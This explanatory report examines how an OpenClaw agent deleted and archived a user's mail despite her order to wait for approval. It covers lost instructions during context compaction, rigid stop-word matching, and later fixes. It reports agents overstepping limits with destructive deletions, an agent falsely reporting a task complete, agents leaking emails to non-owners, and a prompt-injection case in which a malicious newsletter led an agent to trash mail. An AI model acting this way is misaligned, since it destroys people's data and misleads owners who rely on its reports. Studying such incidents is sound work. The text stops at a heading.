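The agent's later admission does little to help decide between these explanations, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. An open question such as "What did I tell you about this inbox?" would have been a better test. If the agent had quoted her order in reply, it must have had access to the text, but this would not have been conclusive, since an agent with access to the host can look up old messages in the transcript.

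### The records that would decide it

The session transcript would settle most of this. OpenClaw stores it on the host and only appends to it. The transcript includes the messages, the commands with their results, and every compaction summary, along with the number of tokens before each compaction and a pointer to the first message Pi kept. Anyone with the file could look for the first command that removed mail from the real inbox and check what came before it.

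- If there was no compaction before that command, Yue's explanation is wrong.
- If there was one, and neither the summary nor the kept messages contained her order, the order was lost as she described. The wording of the summary would also show whether it had turned suggestions into deletions.
- If the order was still in the summary or the kept messages, the model had it and broke it.

A separate file, `sessions.json`, records the number of compactions in a session and the time of the last memory flush. The daily log would show whether the flush saved the instruction to wait, and the standing files would show whether a "be proactive" line remained. To repeat the run, a researcher would also need the model's name, the OpenClaw version and the compaction settings. Yue is not known to have published any of these.

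### Later changes to compaction and memory

OpenClaw has since changed several parts of this process, although the available change notes do not mention Yue's case.

In the most relevant change, code from April makes OpenClaw (2026) restore two sections of AGENTS.md, which holds standing rules, after each compaction. The default sections are "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", but owners can choose others, and the limit is 1,800 characters. A line under "Red Lines" that forbids removing mail without approval would therefore return to the model after every compaction. OpenClaw's developers had meanwhile removed its automatic post-compaction warning, partly because attackers could have used it to plant instructions.

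The memory flush became stricter. The newer prompt tells the agent to add to the daily log without overwriting it, and a change called *fix(memory-flush): ban timestamped variant files in default flush prompt* stops agents from splitting a day's notes across several files. The prompt also forbids editing MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md during the flush. This protects the standing rules from careless edits, but it also means that an order saved by the flush still goes into the daily log.

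Owners gained more control over the compaction itself. By April they could turn on a short notice, such as "Compacting context…", at the start of each compaction, according to OpenClaw's documentation. By May they could assign the summary to a different model, according to OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*. Chen's swapped summaries suggest that this setting affects safety as well as cost. In February, owners could already start a compaction with the command `/compact`, followed by instructions about what to focus on. After a manual compaction in the May version, the agent continues from the summary alone unless the owner has set an amount of recent text to keep.

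Researchers have tested a more direct remedy, keeping the user's rules out of the summary and adding them back word for word. Chen did this with about 47 tokens of text per session, and violations after ordinary compaction fell from 30% to zero. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small model picked out standing instructions as the user gave them, and over 90% survived. According to OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026, its standard compaction still worked differently. The model continued with the summary and the recent messages, so an old order given only in chat depended on the summary unless the agent had written it to a file.

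## Why her messages did not stop the agent

Yue is not known to have published the files that would show what became of her order to wait. Her later messages' failure is easier to explain because OpenClaw's code and documentation are public. OpenClaw's software recognizes certain stop phrases as orders to abort. If one arrives while the agent is working, the Gateway ends the task without involving the model. Any other message is ordinary text for the model to read, and in February 2026 OpenClaw by default delivered such text only after the task had ended. None of Yue's four messages was a stop phrase at the time.

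### The six stop words

In February the stop phrases were the command `/stop` and six single words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The Gateway removed any spaces at either end of a message, converted it to lower case and checked whether the result was on the list. Both the list and the matching rule appear in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the code change that lengthened the list soon afterwards.

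The whole message had to match a stop word. "Stop" and "STOP" both worked, but "Stop now" was treated as ordinary text. So was "stop!", because the old rule left the exclamation mark in place. The developers made the rule this strict on purpose, and one of their automatic tests at the time required that "stop please" not abort anything.

Yue is not known to have said which version she was running, but the version hardly matters. The same six words appear in a January code change, Clawdbot's *fix: /stop aborts subagents*, and they were still the full list when the developers replaced it in late February.

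According to the documentation that accompanied the change, a stop phrase aborted the current run, discarded any messages waiting in that session, and stopped any sub-agents (helper agents started by the main agent). The Gateway handled stop phrases outside the normal message queue, so they took effect even when the agent was busy.

Owners could look up how to stop a task, but the instructions were not always reliable. In January, Clawdbot's *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections* added an answer on how to cancel a running task. It recommended `/stop` and listed `/abort`, `/esc` and `/exit` as alternatives. But OpenClaw's tests from late February required that `/abort` not stop a task. By then the developers had corrected the FAQ to give the words without the slash, but the list was some 2,800 lines into the source file. OpenClaw's browser dashboard also had a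 Stop button. WhatsApp has no such button, and by default the dashboard opened only on the computer running OpenClaw.

### What happened to every other message

OpenClaw allows only one run at a time in each session, because two could collide over the same files. Ordinary messages that arrive in the meantime go through a queue. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation dated 16 January, describes several settings for it, including these:

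- `collect`, the default, holds new messages until the current run ends and then gives them to the model together, as one new turn.
- `followup` also holds them until the run ends, but without combining them.
- `steer` inserts the message into the current run. Once the command in progress finishes, OpenClaw cancels the commands that were still pending.
- `interrupt` aborts the current run and starts a new one with the latest message.

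Under the default, Yue's messages would have waited in the queue while the agent removed her mail. If the run had finished by itself, the model would then have received all four at once, from "What's going on?" to "STOP OPENCLAW", too late to prevent the deletions. But Yue killed the processes first. The queue was part of the running Gateway, so the messages were probably lost when it stopped and may never have reached the model.

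Yue is not known to have said which queue setting she used. It was almost certainly not `interrupt`, because her first question would have ended the run. `steer` is harder to rule out, but it would mean that the model received three direct orders between commands, starting with "Do not do that", and carried on after each one. A model can do that, but the default setting explains the same screenshot without assuming that it did.

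Willison describes the screenshot as showing the agent "ignoring the user's repeated requests to stop", which is how it looked from the phone. If the default applied, those requests had not reached the model. The typing indicator may have added to the confusion. On apps that support it, it appeared as soon as a message entered the queue, so an owner could easily think the agent was reading the message.

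Yue could have prevented this by sending `/queue interrupt` in the chat beforehand, which would have made every later message abort the task in progress. But an owner has to know about the setting before the emergency, and it is a nuisance in ordinary use because any afterthought, such as "and check the other folder too", also aborts the task.

### The advice to "just say stop"

On 23 February an X user told Yue, "If you had just said 'stop' it aborts whatever it's doing", and added that she should say it several times if several tasks were queued. PC Gamer (2026) embedded the reply without naming its author, and reported no answer from Yue. According to Tom's Hardware, other readers told her that a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw.

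If Yue had sent only "stop" at 6:01 instead of "Do not do that", the Gateway should have recognized it and aborted the run. She should not have needed to repeat it, because according to the documentation one stop also clears the messages waiting in the same session.

"Whatever it's doing" is a little too strong, though, because an OpenClaw agent can start a shell command in the background and continue with other work while it runs. The January FAQ gave a separate command for ending such a process, and in the current version owners have to ask the agent to run that command. If Yue's agent had put its deletion loop in the background, "stop" might have ended the agent's run and left the loop going. We can't tell from the visible commands whether the loop was in the background.

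Time limits might not have helped either. OpenClaw's update feed shows that release 2026.2.22, from the same weekend, removed the default time limit on background commands because the limit had been cutting off long jobs that their owners wanted finished.

### Release 2026.2.24

OpenClaw soon added many more stop phrases to the list. Its update feed dates release 2026.2.24 to 02:59 UTC on 25 February, less than two days after Yue's post. The new phrases come first in the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), as change 25103, with thanks to GitHub users steipete (Steinberger) and vincentkoc.

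The change added phrases such as "stop openclaw", "stop agent", "stop doing anything" and "please stop", as well as stop words in nine other languages. It also made the matching more forgiving. The Gateway now:

1. removes spaces at either end and converts the message to lower case,
2. turns curly apostrophes, which many phones insert automatically, into straight ones,
3. reduces repeated spaces to one,
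4. removes punctuation from the end, so that "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" becomes "stop openclaw",
5. checks whether the result is on the list.

The last step works as before, so the whole message still has to match. Applied to Yue's messages, and assuming the default queue setting, the two versions give these results:

| Yue's message | Six-word list | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | Waits in the queue | Waits in the queue |
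| "Do not do that" | Waits in the queue | Aborts the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | Waits in the queue | Aborts the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | Waits in the queue | Aborts the run |

With the new version, the agent's run would have ended at 6:01, two minutes before Yue's last message and some time before she reached the Mac mini. The abort would also have deleted her 6:00 question from the queue, so the agent would not have answered it.

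All three of her orders are on the new list, and the form of two of them is hard to explain as a coincidence. Few people drawing up a list of likely stop messages would think of "Stop don't do anything", which runs two commands together without a comma, but the developers entered it in several spellings. They also tested "STOP OPENCLAW" in capitals, just as Yue had typed it.

The first version of the change left out "Do not do that", and its tests required that the phrase not stop anything. The developers reversed this before the release and added the exact phrase. Otherwise, it would have been the only one of Yue's three orders that still failed.

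Even so, no known statement from the developers connects the change to her case. The stated purpose of the code change is to catch "emergency stop messages" more reliably, and neither the change nor the release notes mention Yue. OpenClaw Newsletter (2026), a daily digest of project news, covered her story and the new stop phrases as separate items in its 25 February issue. The wording and timing still strongly suggest a link, and someone on the project very probably referred to her screenshot while writing the list.

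### User error or a badly designed stop

Many of the people who answered Yue thought she simply hadn't known the command to stop the agent. This criticism has some merit. The command was short, obvious and covered in the documentation. It is reasonable to expect someone to learn how to switch an agent off, and to try it once on an unimportant job, before giving the agent access to a full mailbox. Yue would have had plenty of chances to do this during her weeks with the toy inbox.

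She called the episode a rookie mistake when explaining her overconfidence in the workflow. She is not known to have said whether she had heard of the stop words.

The other view is that an emergency stop should not depend on exact wording, especially in a program that people operate by writing ordinary sentences. An owner who types "check this inbox too" and gets what she wanted has no reason to suspect that "STOP OPENCLAW" will work less well than "stop". People in a hurry also tend to add words for emphasis, and under the February rule any added word turned the command into a message for later. Nothing in Willison's description of the screenshot suggests that OpenClaw warned her about this. With an automatic reply such as "Your message is waiting. Send 'stop' to abort", she would have known what to do at 6:00.

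Strict matching keeps ordinary requests from stopping the agent by accident. Owners use the same chat for everything, so if OpenClaw reacted to any message containing "stop" or "wait", a request like "wait for Anna's answer before you book the train" would abort whatever was running. But a false alarm only means that the owner has to restart a task, while a missed stop may leave her searching the trash for several hundred emails or finding that they are gone for good. For an agent that can delete things, it makes sense to accept a fair number of false alarms.

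The two explanations are compatible. Yue didn't send the one word that would probably have ended the run. She did send three messages that no human assistant could have misunderstood, but because of the software's design, none of them counted as a command to stop. That design was the more serious failing, since it would have affected other owners too, and it was the one OpenClaw's developers set about fixing.

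They fixed it only in part. The longer list catches more messages, but a message still has to match an entry on it. The new rule removes punctuation only from the end of a message, so "Stop, don't do anything" would have gone into the queue because of its comma. "Stop deleting my email" would have been queued too. In OpenClaw's tests from April 2026, "do not do that" aborts a task, but "please do not do that" does not.

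### How stopping works now

At the end of April, OpenClaw changed how it handles messages that don't match the list. Ordinary text now goes into the active run by default instead of waiting for the run to end, according to the October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. A message such as "Stop deleting my email" would therefore reach the model while some of the email could still be saved.

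This is a weaker protection than a stop phrase. According to OpenClaw's queue documentation, commands already running will finish, and the model receives the new message only before its next decision. If the agent has written its whole deletion loop as one command, the model won't receive the message until the loop is done. Even then, the model has to obey the message, whereas a stop phrase works regardless of how the model interprets the phrase.

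The list has kept changing. The documented phrases now include "halt" but not "wait", which was one of the original six. The documentation doesn't give a reason, but "wait" was probably too common in normal conversation. An owner who learned "wait" in February and uses it now would be sending ordinary text.

Even a correct stop phrase has sometimes failed. A June issue of OpenClaw Newsletter lists a fix for `/stop`, which until then had done nothing while a long `/compact` command was running. Owners start that kind of compaction by hand, so the bug does not explain Yue's case. In *My OpenClaw agent started writing nonsense*, Winstand retells a Reddit post about an agent that printed gibberish and did not respond to "/abort" or "stop". "/abort" is not a stop phrase, but "stop" should have worked. Winstand concluded that owners need a kill switch outside the chat. The evidence for this failure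 is second-hand, but the advice also fits Yue's experience, since she could stop her agent only at the Mac mini.

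## Other reports of OpenClaw deleting or archiving email

Of the known reports from January to April 2026 of OpenClaw removing email in bulk, only Yue's has a named owner, a quoted instruction and screenshots. Three other accounts have none of these but may describe separate incidents. The most specific is in Civic's *OpenClaw*, an undated web page from a company that sells access controls for AI agents. It describes an agent that deleted 2,611 email threads. The website opcldatabase, which gives security advice to people who run agents, lists a case in which an agent moved 800 emails to the trash. The third is *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

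| | Civic | opcldatabase | OECD, 28 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Not given | Not given (page updated 18 April 2026) | Not given |
| Owner | Not named | Not named | Unnamed businesses, apparently in Taiwan |
| Instruction | Apparently to organize the inbox | Apparently to sort incoming mail | Not given |
| What the agent did | Deleted mail, ignored a stop command, apologized | Trashed mail matching "invoice" after reading a malicious newsletter | Deleted "important emails" |
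| Amount | 2,611 threads | 800 emails | Not given |
| Recovery | "No undo" | Not given | Not given |
| Evidence | None in Civic's summary | None | None |

### The 2,611 threads

Civic calls the story a real incident, but its summary doesn't link to a post, a log or a news article, and the number 2,611 has no known earlier source. The figure could have come from a customer or from a social media post that has since disappeared, or it could have been made up.

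A thread is an email conversation, so 2,611 threads contain at least that many messages and probably many more. The choice of unit is slight evidence that the report is real, because gog's search command returns threads and an agent reporting on its own work might well use that count. A copywriter inventing a disaster would more likely have written "thousands of emails", although a precise number is also easy to make up.

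Civic's story resembles Yue's, in which the agent also carried on after she told it to stop and later apologized. The resemblance is limited evidence of a common origin, because any owner who phrased the order to stop as an ordinary sentence would have had the same experience that February, and language models apologize readily. The number in Civic's story doesn't fit Yue's case well either, since her agent put the total in the hundreds. Civic's version also lacks the order to wait for approval, which was the main point of Yue's story.

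The story about the 2,611 threads may describe a second incident, distort Yue's, or be an illustrative example that somebody labeled as real. Without an owner or a date, nobody can tell which, so it would be a mistake to count it as a second case.

Civic also had a commercial reason to make the story as alarming as possible. Its product sits between OpenClaw and Gmail, gives the agent read-only access by default, and blocks and logs any request to delete. "No undo" would be accurate only if the agent had deleted the threads permanently or the owner had left them in the trash too long. Civic does show an unprotected agent causing permanent deletion, but this is in a side-by-side product demonstration, which doesn't necessarily show what happened to the 2,611 threads.

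### The newsletter and the 800 emails

The opcldatabase example would be a different kind of failure from Yue's, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. In this example, the instructions were in a newsletter.

The technique is real and could easily have caused the damage, but opcldatabase describes the program only as "an email-triage agent", which might not have been OpenClaw. It also says the agent "archived" the emails "into trash", which confuses archiving with deleting.

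The example appears under "Real-world examples", below a list of precautions, and illustrates them so neatly that it may have been written to fit them. One of the precautions opcldatabase recommends is having the agent label every email it touches, so that the owner can check or undo its work as a batch. With such a label, Yue could have counted the affected messages in one search.

### The OECD entries

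The OECD's monitor groups news articles about harm from AI into entries and adds AI-generated summaries. Yue's case is covered in *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), dated 23 February. An entry dated 28 February, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach*, looks at first like another case because its summary blames OpenClaw for the "unintended deletion of user emails and hard drive data" and does not mention Yue.

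This entry very probably repeats Yue's case. It rests on five Chinese-language articles published between 28 February and 2 March. One is an interview about robots, in which the monitor found no actual harm. Two are about attackers hijacking agents, including through a flaw called ClawJacked. Only the other two concern deleted email. According to the monitor's note on one of them, from the technology site TMTPost, OpenClaw deleted emails uncontrollably and this required "emergency intervention". That fits Yue's run to her Mac mini, which had been in the news for a week.

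The other article, from the financial site Eastmoney, has a headline about who pays when a "cyber secretary" deletes email on its own initiative. The article also seems to be the source of the hard drive claim. The monitor's note does not identify the drive's owner, and it is unclear whether OpenClaw erased it.

Two more entries followed in March. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agents Cause Data Loss and Operational Disruption Due to Malfunctions* (2026), dated 26 March, mentions "unauthorized deletion of sensitive data" but not email. The monitor's explanation of why this counted as an incident cites only service outages and security flaws, not deletion.

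Of the four entries, the one dated 28 March is the most likely to involve a separate email case. It reports that agents deleted important emails and made unauthorized credit card purchases, and according to its summary, such incidents have occurred in Taiwan. However, the summary refers to "AI agents like OpenClaw", so a different program may have been responsible. The incidents in Taiwan may also have involved only the purchases.

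The emails could also be Yue's again. An article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu similarly pairs two OpenClaw mishaps. In the first, somebody ran up charges on a user's credit card after the user had left OpenClaw exposed to the internet. In the second, Yue lost what Huanqiu reports as more than 200 emails. If a Taiwanese article used the same two examples, an AI-generated summary could easily have presented them as local incidents. This is a guess, but the entry by itself establishes little.

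Fong reports in *AI agent OpenClaw sparks security alarm in China* that China's national computer emergency team issued a warning about OpenClaw on 10 March. One of the four risks the team listed was accidental deletion after the agent misreads an instruction, but it did not report any particular user's case.

### One event with several victims

Some retellings changed Yue's case so much that a reader could mistake them for reports about other people. On 23 February, the news site ClawdBytes (2026) described the victim as a Meta engineer and said OpenClaw's developers had revoked the agent's access token and restored the mailbox from a backup in about 45 minutes. A day later, ClawdBytes said a Meta director had lost every message, with no copies left in the archive or the trash.

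Anyone collecting incidents from headlines could record these as two cases, one with a full recovery and one with a total loss. The full recovery is not credible because OpenClaw's developers have neither the owners' access tokens nor copies of their mailboxes. The total loss is not credible either, because it contradicts the message from Yue's agent, which listed archiving and trashing.

Other copies of Yue's story are easier to recognize. One, from whatschat, describes a "Mass Deletion Incident" that has set off a "Security Crisis", but it names Yue, quotes her post and credits Krebs on Security.

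### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), published on 4 February, is about Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina. He began using OpenClaw at the end of January, while snowed in at home, and had it email him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Boyd, the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts.

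No email disappeared, so this is not a second deletion case, but unlike the three accounts above, it involves a named person whom a reporter could question. Like Yue, Boyd started with a small, harmless job and ran into trouble after giving the agent access to something that mattered more. The damage was different, though, because the agent sent messages to Boyd's contacts, and he could not undo that once they had read them. He called OpenClaw a "half-baked rudimentary piece of software".

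### OpenClaw agents with email in a research study

For the paper *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February trying to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, used their own ProtonMail accounts for email, and communicated with people through Discord. The study's timeline ends on 22 February, probably the day Yue's agent removed her mail, and the paper is dated the 23rd. Her report therefore cannot have influenced what the researchers tried.

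In one case, a researcher called Natalie gave an agent named Ash a fictional password to keep secret. Ash belonged to somebody else, a researcher called Chris. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, Natalie asked it to delete the email concerned. Events then went as follows:

1. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, because its setup was incomplete. It suggested partial solutions, and Natalie kept pressing.
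2. It found that it could reset the whole email account on its own machine, and described this as a "nuclear" solution.
3. Natalie approved. Ash asked her again, and she approved again.
4. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the reset was complete and the secret deleted.

Chris then checked the mailbox on ProtonMail's website and found the email still there. Ash had deleted only its own setup for reading mail, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand.

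Unlike Yue's agent, Ash asked before taking a drastic step. Asking did not help, because Ash asked the wrong person and the step could not achieve its purpose. An owner who tells an agent to get approval may also have to specify whose approval counts, at least if other people can message the agent.

Ash's false report matters for Yue's case as well, because the best figure for her loss comes from her agent. The researchers found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete although the state of the computer contradicted it. An agent's statement about what it deleted is therefore a poor substitute for a look at the mailbox. (Yue's agent also used the words "nuclear option", but programmers commonly use the phrase for a drastic fix, so it says nothing about which model she had. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5.)

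The study also describes email failures that did not involve deletion. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. They eventually limited it to unread mail. The agent Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that were unrelated to him. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when asked for the whole email, it provided the text with the number included.

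One experiment is relevant to whether a stop phrase would have saved Yue's mail. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to watch a file for changes. Ash started two background scripts that would run forever, reported that the setup was complete, and moved on. This makes it more plausible that Yue's agent had also put its deletion loop in the background, though Ash was a different agent with a different task.

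The study's researchers were surprised at how often the agents asked for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently, so the study doesn't support the idea that OpenClaw agents generally act without asking. The researchers gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw does by default, including unrestricted use of the command line, and let outsiders talk to the agents, against OpenClaw's security advice. They set out to find ways the agents could fail, not to measure how often they did.

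### Why such reports are hard to count

The lack of a second documented case is only weak evidence that no other case occurred. OpenClaw runs on its owners' computers, so no company has a central record of what all the agents did. Google doesn't have a useful record either, because nothing marks a deletion request from gog as a mistake.

Reports depend on inbox owners, many of whom have little reason to speak up. Someone who finds the missing mail in the trash can move it back in a minute and forget about it. A business that has lost client correspondence may prefer to keep quiet. If the agent only archived the messages, the owner might not notice for months, or might assume that a filter had moved them.

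Users who do complain probably post on Reddit, X or GitHub, under a username. General search engines cover these sites unevenly, and posts from January may use the program's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot. Even in posts that can be found, users may write only that the agent "deleted" some email, without specifying what they lost.

These problems leave real incidents uncounted, while the copied articles and untraceable examples inflate the count. Nobody knows the size of either error, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The number of OpenClaw owners who lost email in bulk that winter could be one or several hundred.

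## How users, the press and institutions reacted

The public argument was almost entirely about Yue, regardless of how many owners lost mail that winter. Her post brought out disagreements about agents that had been building for weeks, and many people who joined in cared little about the details of her case.

### From one post to 10 million views

Yue posted late on a Sunday night in California. Willison quoted her early the next morning, and within twelve hours of the post Fortune had published *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). The article opens with Yue and then turns to agents in general. None of the experts in it comments on her case, so Goldman had probably interviewed them before it happened.

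On the same Monday, Elon Musk wrote on X about "People giving OpenClaw root access to their entire life", above a picture of a person handing a rifle to an ape. Root access is full administrative control of a computer. Musk's text does not mention Yue or email, but IBTimes UK presented it as a response to her. Two days later, OpenClaw Newsletter counted more than 45,000 interactions with Musk's remark and its reposts, compared with about 500 for the item about the inbox.

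The story reached the programmers' forum Slashdot on Tuesday evening, through a link to TechCrunch's report. Ahmed writes that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by 5 March. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read it. Yue had a modest following, according to Ahmed, so most of the views must have come through reposts and X's recommendations. That week a speaker brought up the case on the main stage of Mobile World Congress, a large technology fair in Barcelona.

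### The "rookie mistake"

Much of the first reaction was ridicule. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* called it "not exactly reassuring" that someone with Yue's job had made beginner's mistakes. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete* described her as "supposedly" the person at Meta who keeps powerful AI tools from going rogue. Readers were harsher in the comments on Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), where the user Junta could not imagine having confidence in such a researcher and others said they would have fired her.

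Many of these commenters judged Yue by the standards of the wrong profession. Slashdot's headline called her a security researcher, and they faulted her for neglecting backups and access limits, which are basic to computer security. Someone can be good at alignment research without ever having managed a server, but that only partly excuses her. Alignment researchers commonly worry that a system will behave well in a small trial and badly in wider use, and Yue had trusted such a trial. She made the same point when she joked that "alignment researchers aren't immune to misalignment".

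Her defenders stressed that she had owned up. Tom's Hardware wrote that she "had the guts to admit" a mistake caused by complacency, and Ahmed called hers "an honest post". She also published her exact words and the time she sent each message, which let other people work out why none of the messages had stopped the agent. OpenClaw's developers added her phrases to the stop list within two days. One Slashdot user, gweihir, wondered why she had posted at all, since it looked like "self-incrimination". Other owners who lose mail may well keep quiet for the same reason.

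Ahmed instead asked what hope there was for everybody else if a director at Meta had such trouble. The director's job hadn't particularly prepared her to run OpenClaw, though Ahmed and the people who ridiculed the director both assumed it had. At six o'clock that evening she needed to know one stop word, and an alignment researcher is about as likely to know it as any other new user.

A few people suspected a stunt. PC Gamer said the story might not be real, because a bare "stop" seemed the obvious first thing to try, but added that people who panic don't always do the obvious thing. A reader of Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, a competitor of Meta, had just hired OpenClaw's creator, and thought the screenshots might be a planted attack. Such an attack would have worked poorly, since most of the headlines embarrassed Meta.

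### Rules in words and rules in software

A more useful argument was about whether a written instruction can protect anything. Josh Devon, commenting on the Krebs on Security article, wrote that "You can't secure a non-deterministic system with a polite request". A non-deterministic system may respond differently to the same input. Devon wanted software to check every command against fixed rules and refuse forbidden ones, regardless of the model's output. He had an interest in this approach because he was promoting an OpenClaw extension that uses it.

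A Slashdot user called madbrain had come to a similar view from working with coding agents, which kept forgetting instructions such as never to upload code without approval. The user moved the access tokens into a file that only the computer's administrator account could open, and loaded them by hand when needed. madbrain still had to cancel some older tokens because the agent had kept copies.

Others thought Yue had put her rule in the wrong place or phrased it badly. According to Tom's Hardware, an instruction given in the chat was "borderline guaranteed to be forgotten", while one in MEMORY.md would have survived compaction. IBTimes UK reported that some people blamed a poorly defined prompt. That criticism is weak, because "don't action until I tell you to" is hard to misread, and no wording helps once a summary has left it out.

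| Suggestion | Who made it | What it would have changed for Yue |
|---|---|---|
| Put the rule in MEMORY.md | Tom's Hardware | The rule survives compaction, but the model can still break it |
| Use a larger context window | Commenters on X | Compaction comes later, or not at all if the mailbox fits |
| Have a second OpenClaw watch the first | Commenters on X | An earlier stop, if the second agent notices and can end the run |
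| Work on a copy of the mailbox | Commenters on Slashdot | The agent removes the same messages, but only from the copy |
| Block removal in software | Devon and madbrain | The agent can make suggestions and nothing else |

Devon's general claim is a little too strong. In the compaction experiments described earlier, models mostly followed a rule that was still in their context, though the exceptions still matter to someone whose email could be deleted.

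Software limits have drawbacks too. Madbrain wanted to confine the agent to a closed-off part of the computer but found that this made it useless. An owner who must approve several hundred deletions one at a time will probably start approving them unread. But read-only access to the mailbox would have been enough for Yue's task that evening, because she had asked only for suggestions.

In another Slashdot exchange, a user called silentbozo asked whether anyone would give a human assistant the password to their inbox. A user called Tom answered that most executives' assistants already have that kind of access. That is true, but executives can risk granting it because a human assistant will stop when told "do not do that."

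### Agents that work while their owners sleep

Some specialists thought OpenClaw should not be used on a real mailbox at all, and a few had expressed doubts before Yue's post. On 12 February, Fortune (2026) quoted Ben Seri, a cofounder of Zafran Security, as saying "The only rule is that it has no rules". Seri was partly explaining its appeal, since owners could make it do almost anything. Gadget Review's *Meta AI Safety Expert Loses Control of Her Own AI Agent* quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who compared using OpenClaw to handing over all your passwords to "a guy you met at a bar", though he may have said this before the incident.

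For the opposing view, Goldman quoted a viral essay by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. His agent, Skippy, had supposedly done eight hours of work overnight, including organizing files, drafting three project plans and booking travel. When the Mac mini it ran on went offline for six hours, Diamandis "felt withdrawal". He wasn't answering Yue, and the two accounts don't really conflict, since she might have written something similar during her weeks with the toy inbox.

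Most of the people Goldman interviewed fell between the two positions. Yoav Shoham, a cofounder of AI21 Labs, thought agents were fine for simple jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight and picking out interesting items. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe compared an agent to "a toddler that needs to be overseen" and said OpenClaw shouldn't feel safe to most people. Yet Greenstein's agent had arranged for a dry cleaner to collect some clothes, negotiating by email and checking a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup.

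Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, gave a numerical reason for caution. A system that gets 95% of individual steps right, he said, "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting through all twenty without one is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or a little over one in three. This explains why long jobs are riskier than short ones, but it isn't a good model of what went wrong for Yue. Her agent's steps seem to have worked, but the whole plan contradicted what she had asked for. Anadkat's other complaint, that agents have fragile memories and lose track of priorities and constraints, comes much closer.

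Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, recommended deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, what needs a quick review and what a person should decide. Yue had delegated the sorting and kept the decision to remove mail for herself, but she had set that limit only in an instruction, which the agent did not follow. A user called JFPuget said on X that they would stick to supervised use of AI. Yet Yue was watching her agent closely enough to question it and object within a minute, which was of little use because she had no working way to intervene.

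Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester quoted by Krebs on Security, expected companies to adopt agents whatever the risks: "The robot butlers are useful, they're not going away". He may well be right about companies, but individual owners can still decide which accounts to connect. Shoham's test, whether mistakes would do little harm, is a sensible way to choose. Most old mail would pass if the agent can only move messages to the trash, but not if it can delete them permanently.

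### Who is responsible

At Mobile World Congress, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, used Yue's case to ask how anyone could test agents well enough to delegate to them. Ahmed reports that she also warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company escapes blame by saying the algorithm did it. Ahmed interpreted her remarks as a demand for an audit of every step an agent takes, to establish what went wrong and who is responsible.

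Yue's case fits this imperfectly because she blamed herself and no company made excuses, but several parties still shared responsibility. Yue gave the agent access to the mailbox, OpenClaw's developers designed the stop rule, and a company's model, which she hasn't named, wrote the commands. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger among the alleged developers and Yue as both a deployer of the system and a person it harmed.

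Slashdot readers tended to blame one party. One, posting as 93 Escort Wagon, disliked the phrase "went rogue" and argued that programmers whose code destroys data should say they wrote buggy software. Another blamed the result on anyone who lets a computer write its own instructions. The first view fits the agent's failure to obey the stop messages better, but giving it access was entirely Yue's choice, which gives the second some support.

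Crawford's audit would be technically easy here because the session transcript contains the evidence, but the transcript is on the owner's computer. A regulator could require a company that sells an agent service to keep such records and hand them over. With free software that people run at home, an investigator would have to ask the owner for the transcript.

Neither Meta nor Steinberger appears to have commented publicly on the incident. The closest thing to a response from the OpenClaw project is the longer list of stop phrases.

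### Company bans came first

Landymore's article implies that Meta and other companies had already banned OpenClaw when Yue posted, and two earlier reports support this. Financial News' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported on 9 February that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists Meta among the companies with bans. It is dated 16 February, a week before Yue's post.

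Yue's story therefore did not cause these bans, and lost email was not the main reason for them. Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* quotes Kakao's notice about protecting "the company's information assets". The OECD summary lists fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior as reasons. Nothing suggests Yue broke Meta's rule, since she ran the agent on her own computer.

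More restrictions followed in China. Government organizations and large state-owned firms, including leading banks, told employees not to install OpenClaw on office hardware, according to Kaohoon International's *China Restricts OpenClaw AI Use in Government and State Firms*. In mid-March, the technology news site DoNews reported that internal rules at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, barred OpenClaw from the company's core production systems and steered staff toward an approved tool called ByteClaw.

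### Official warnings

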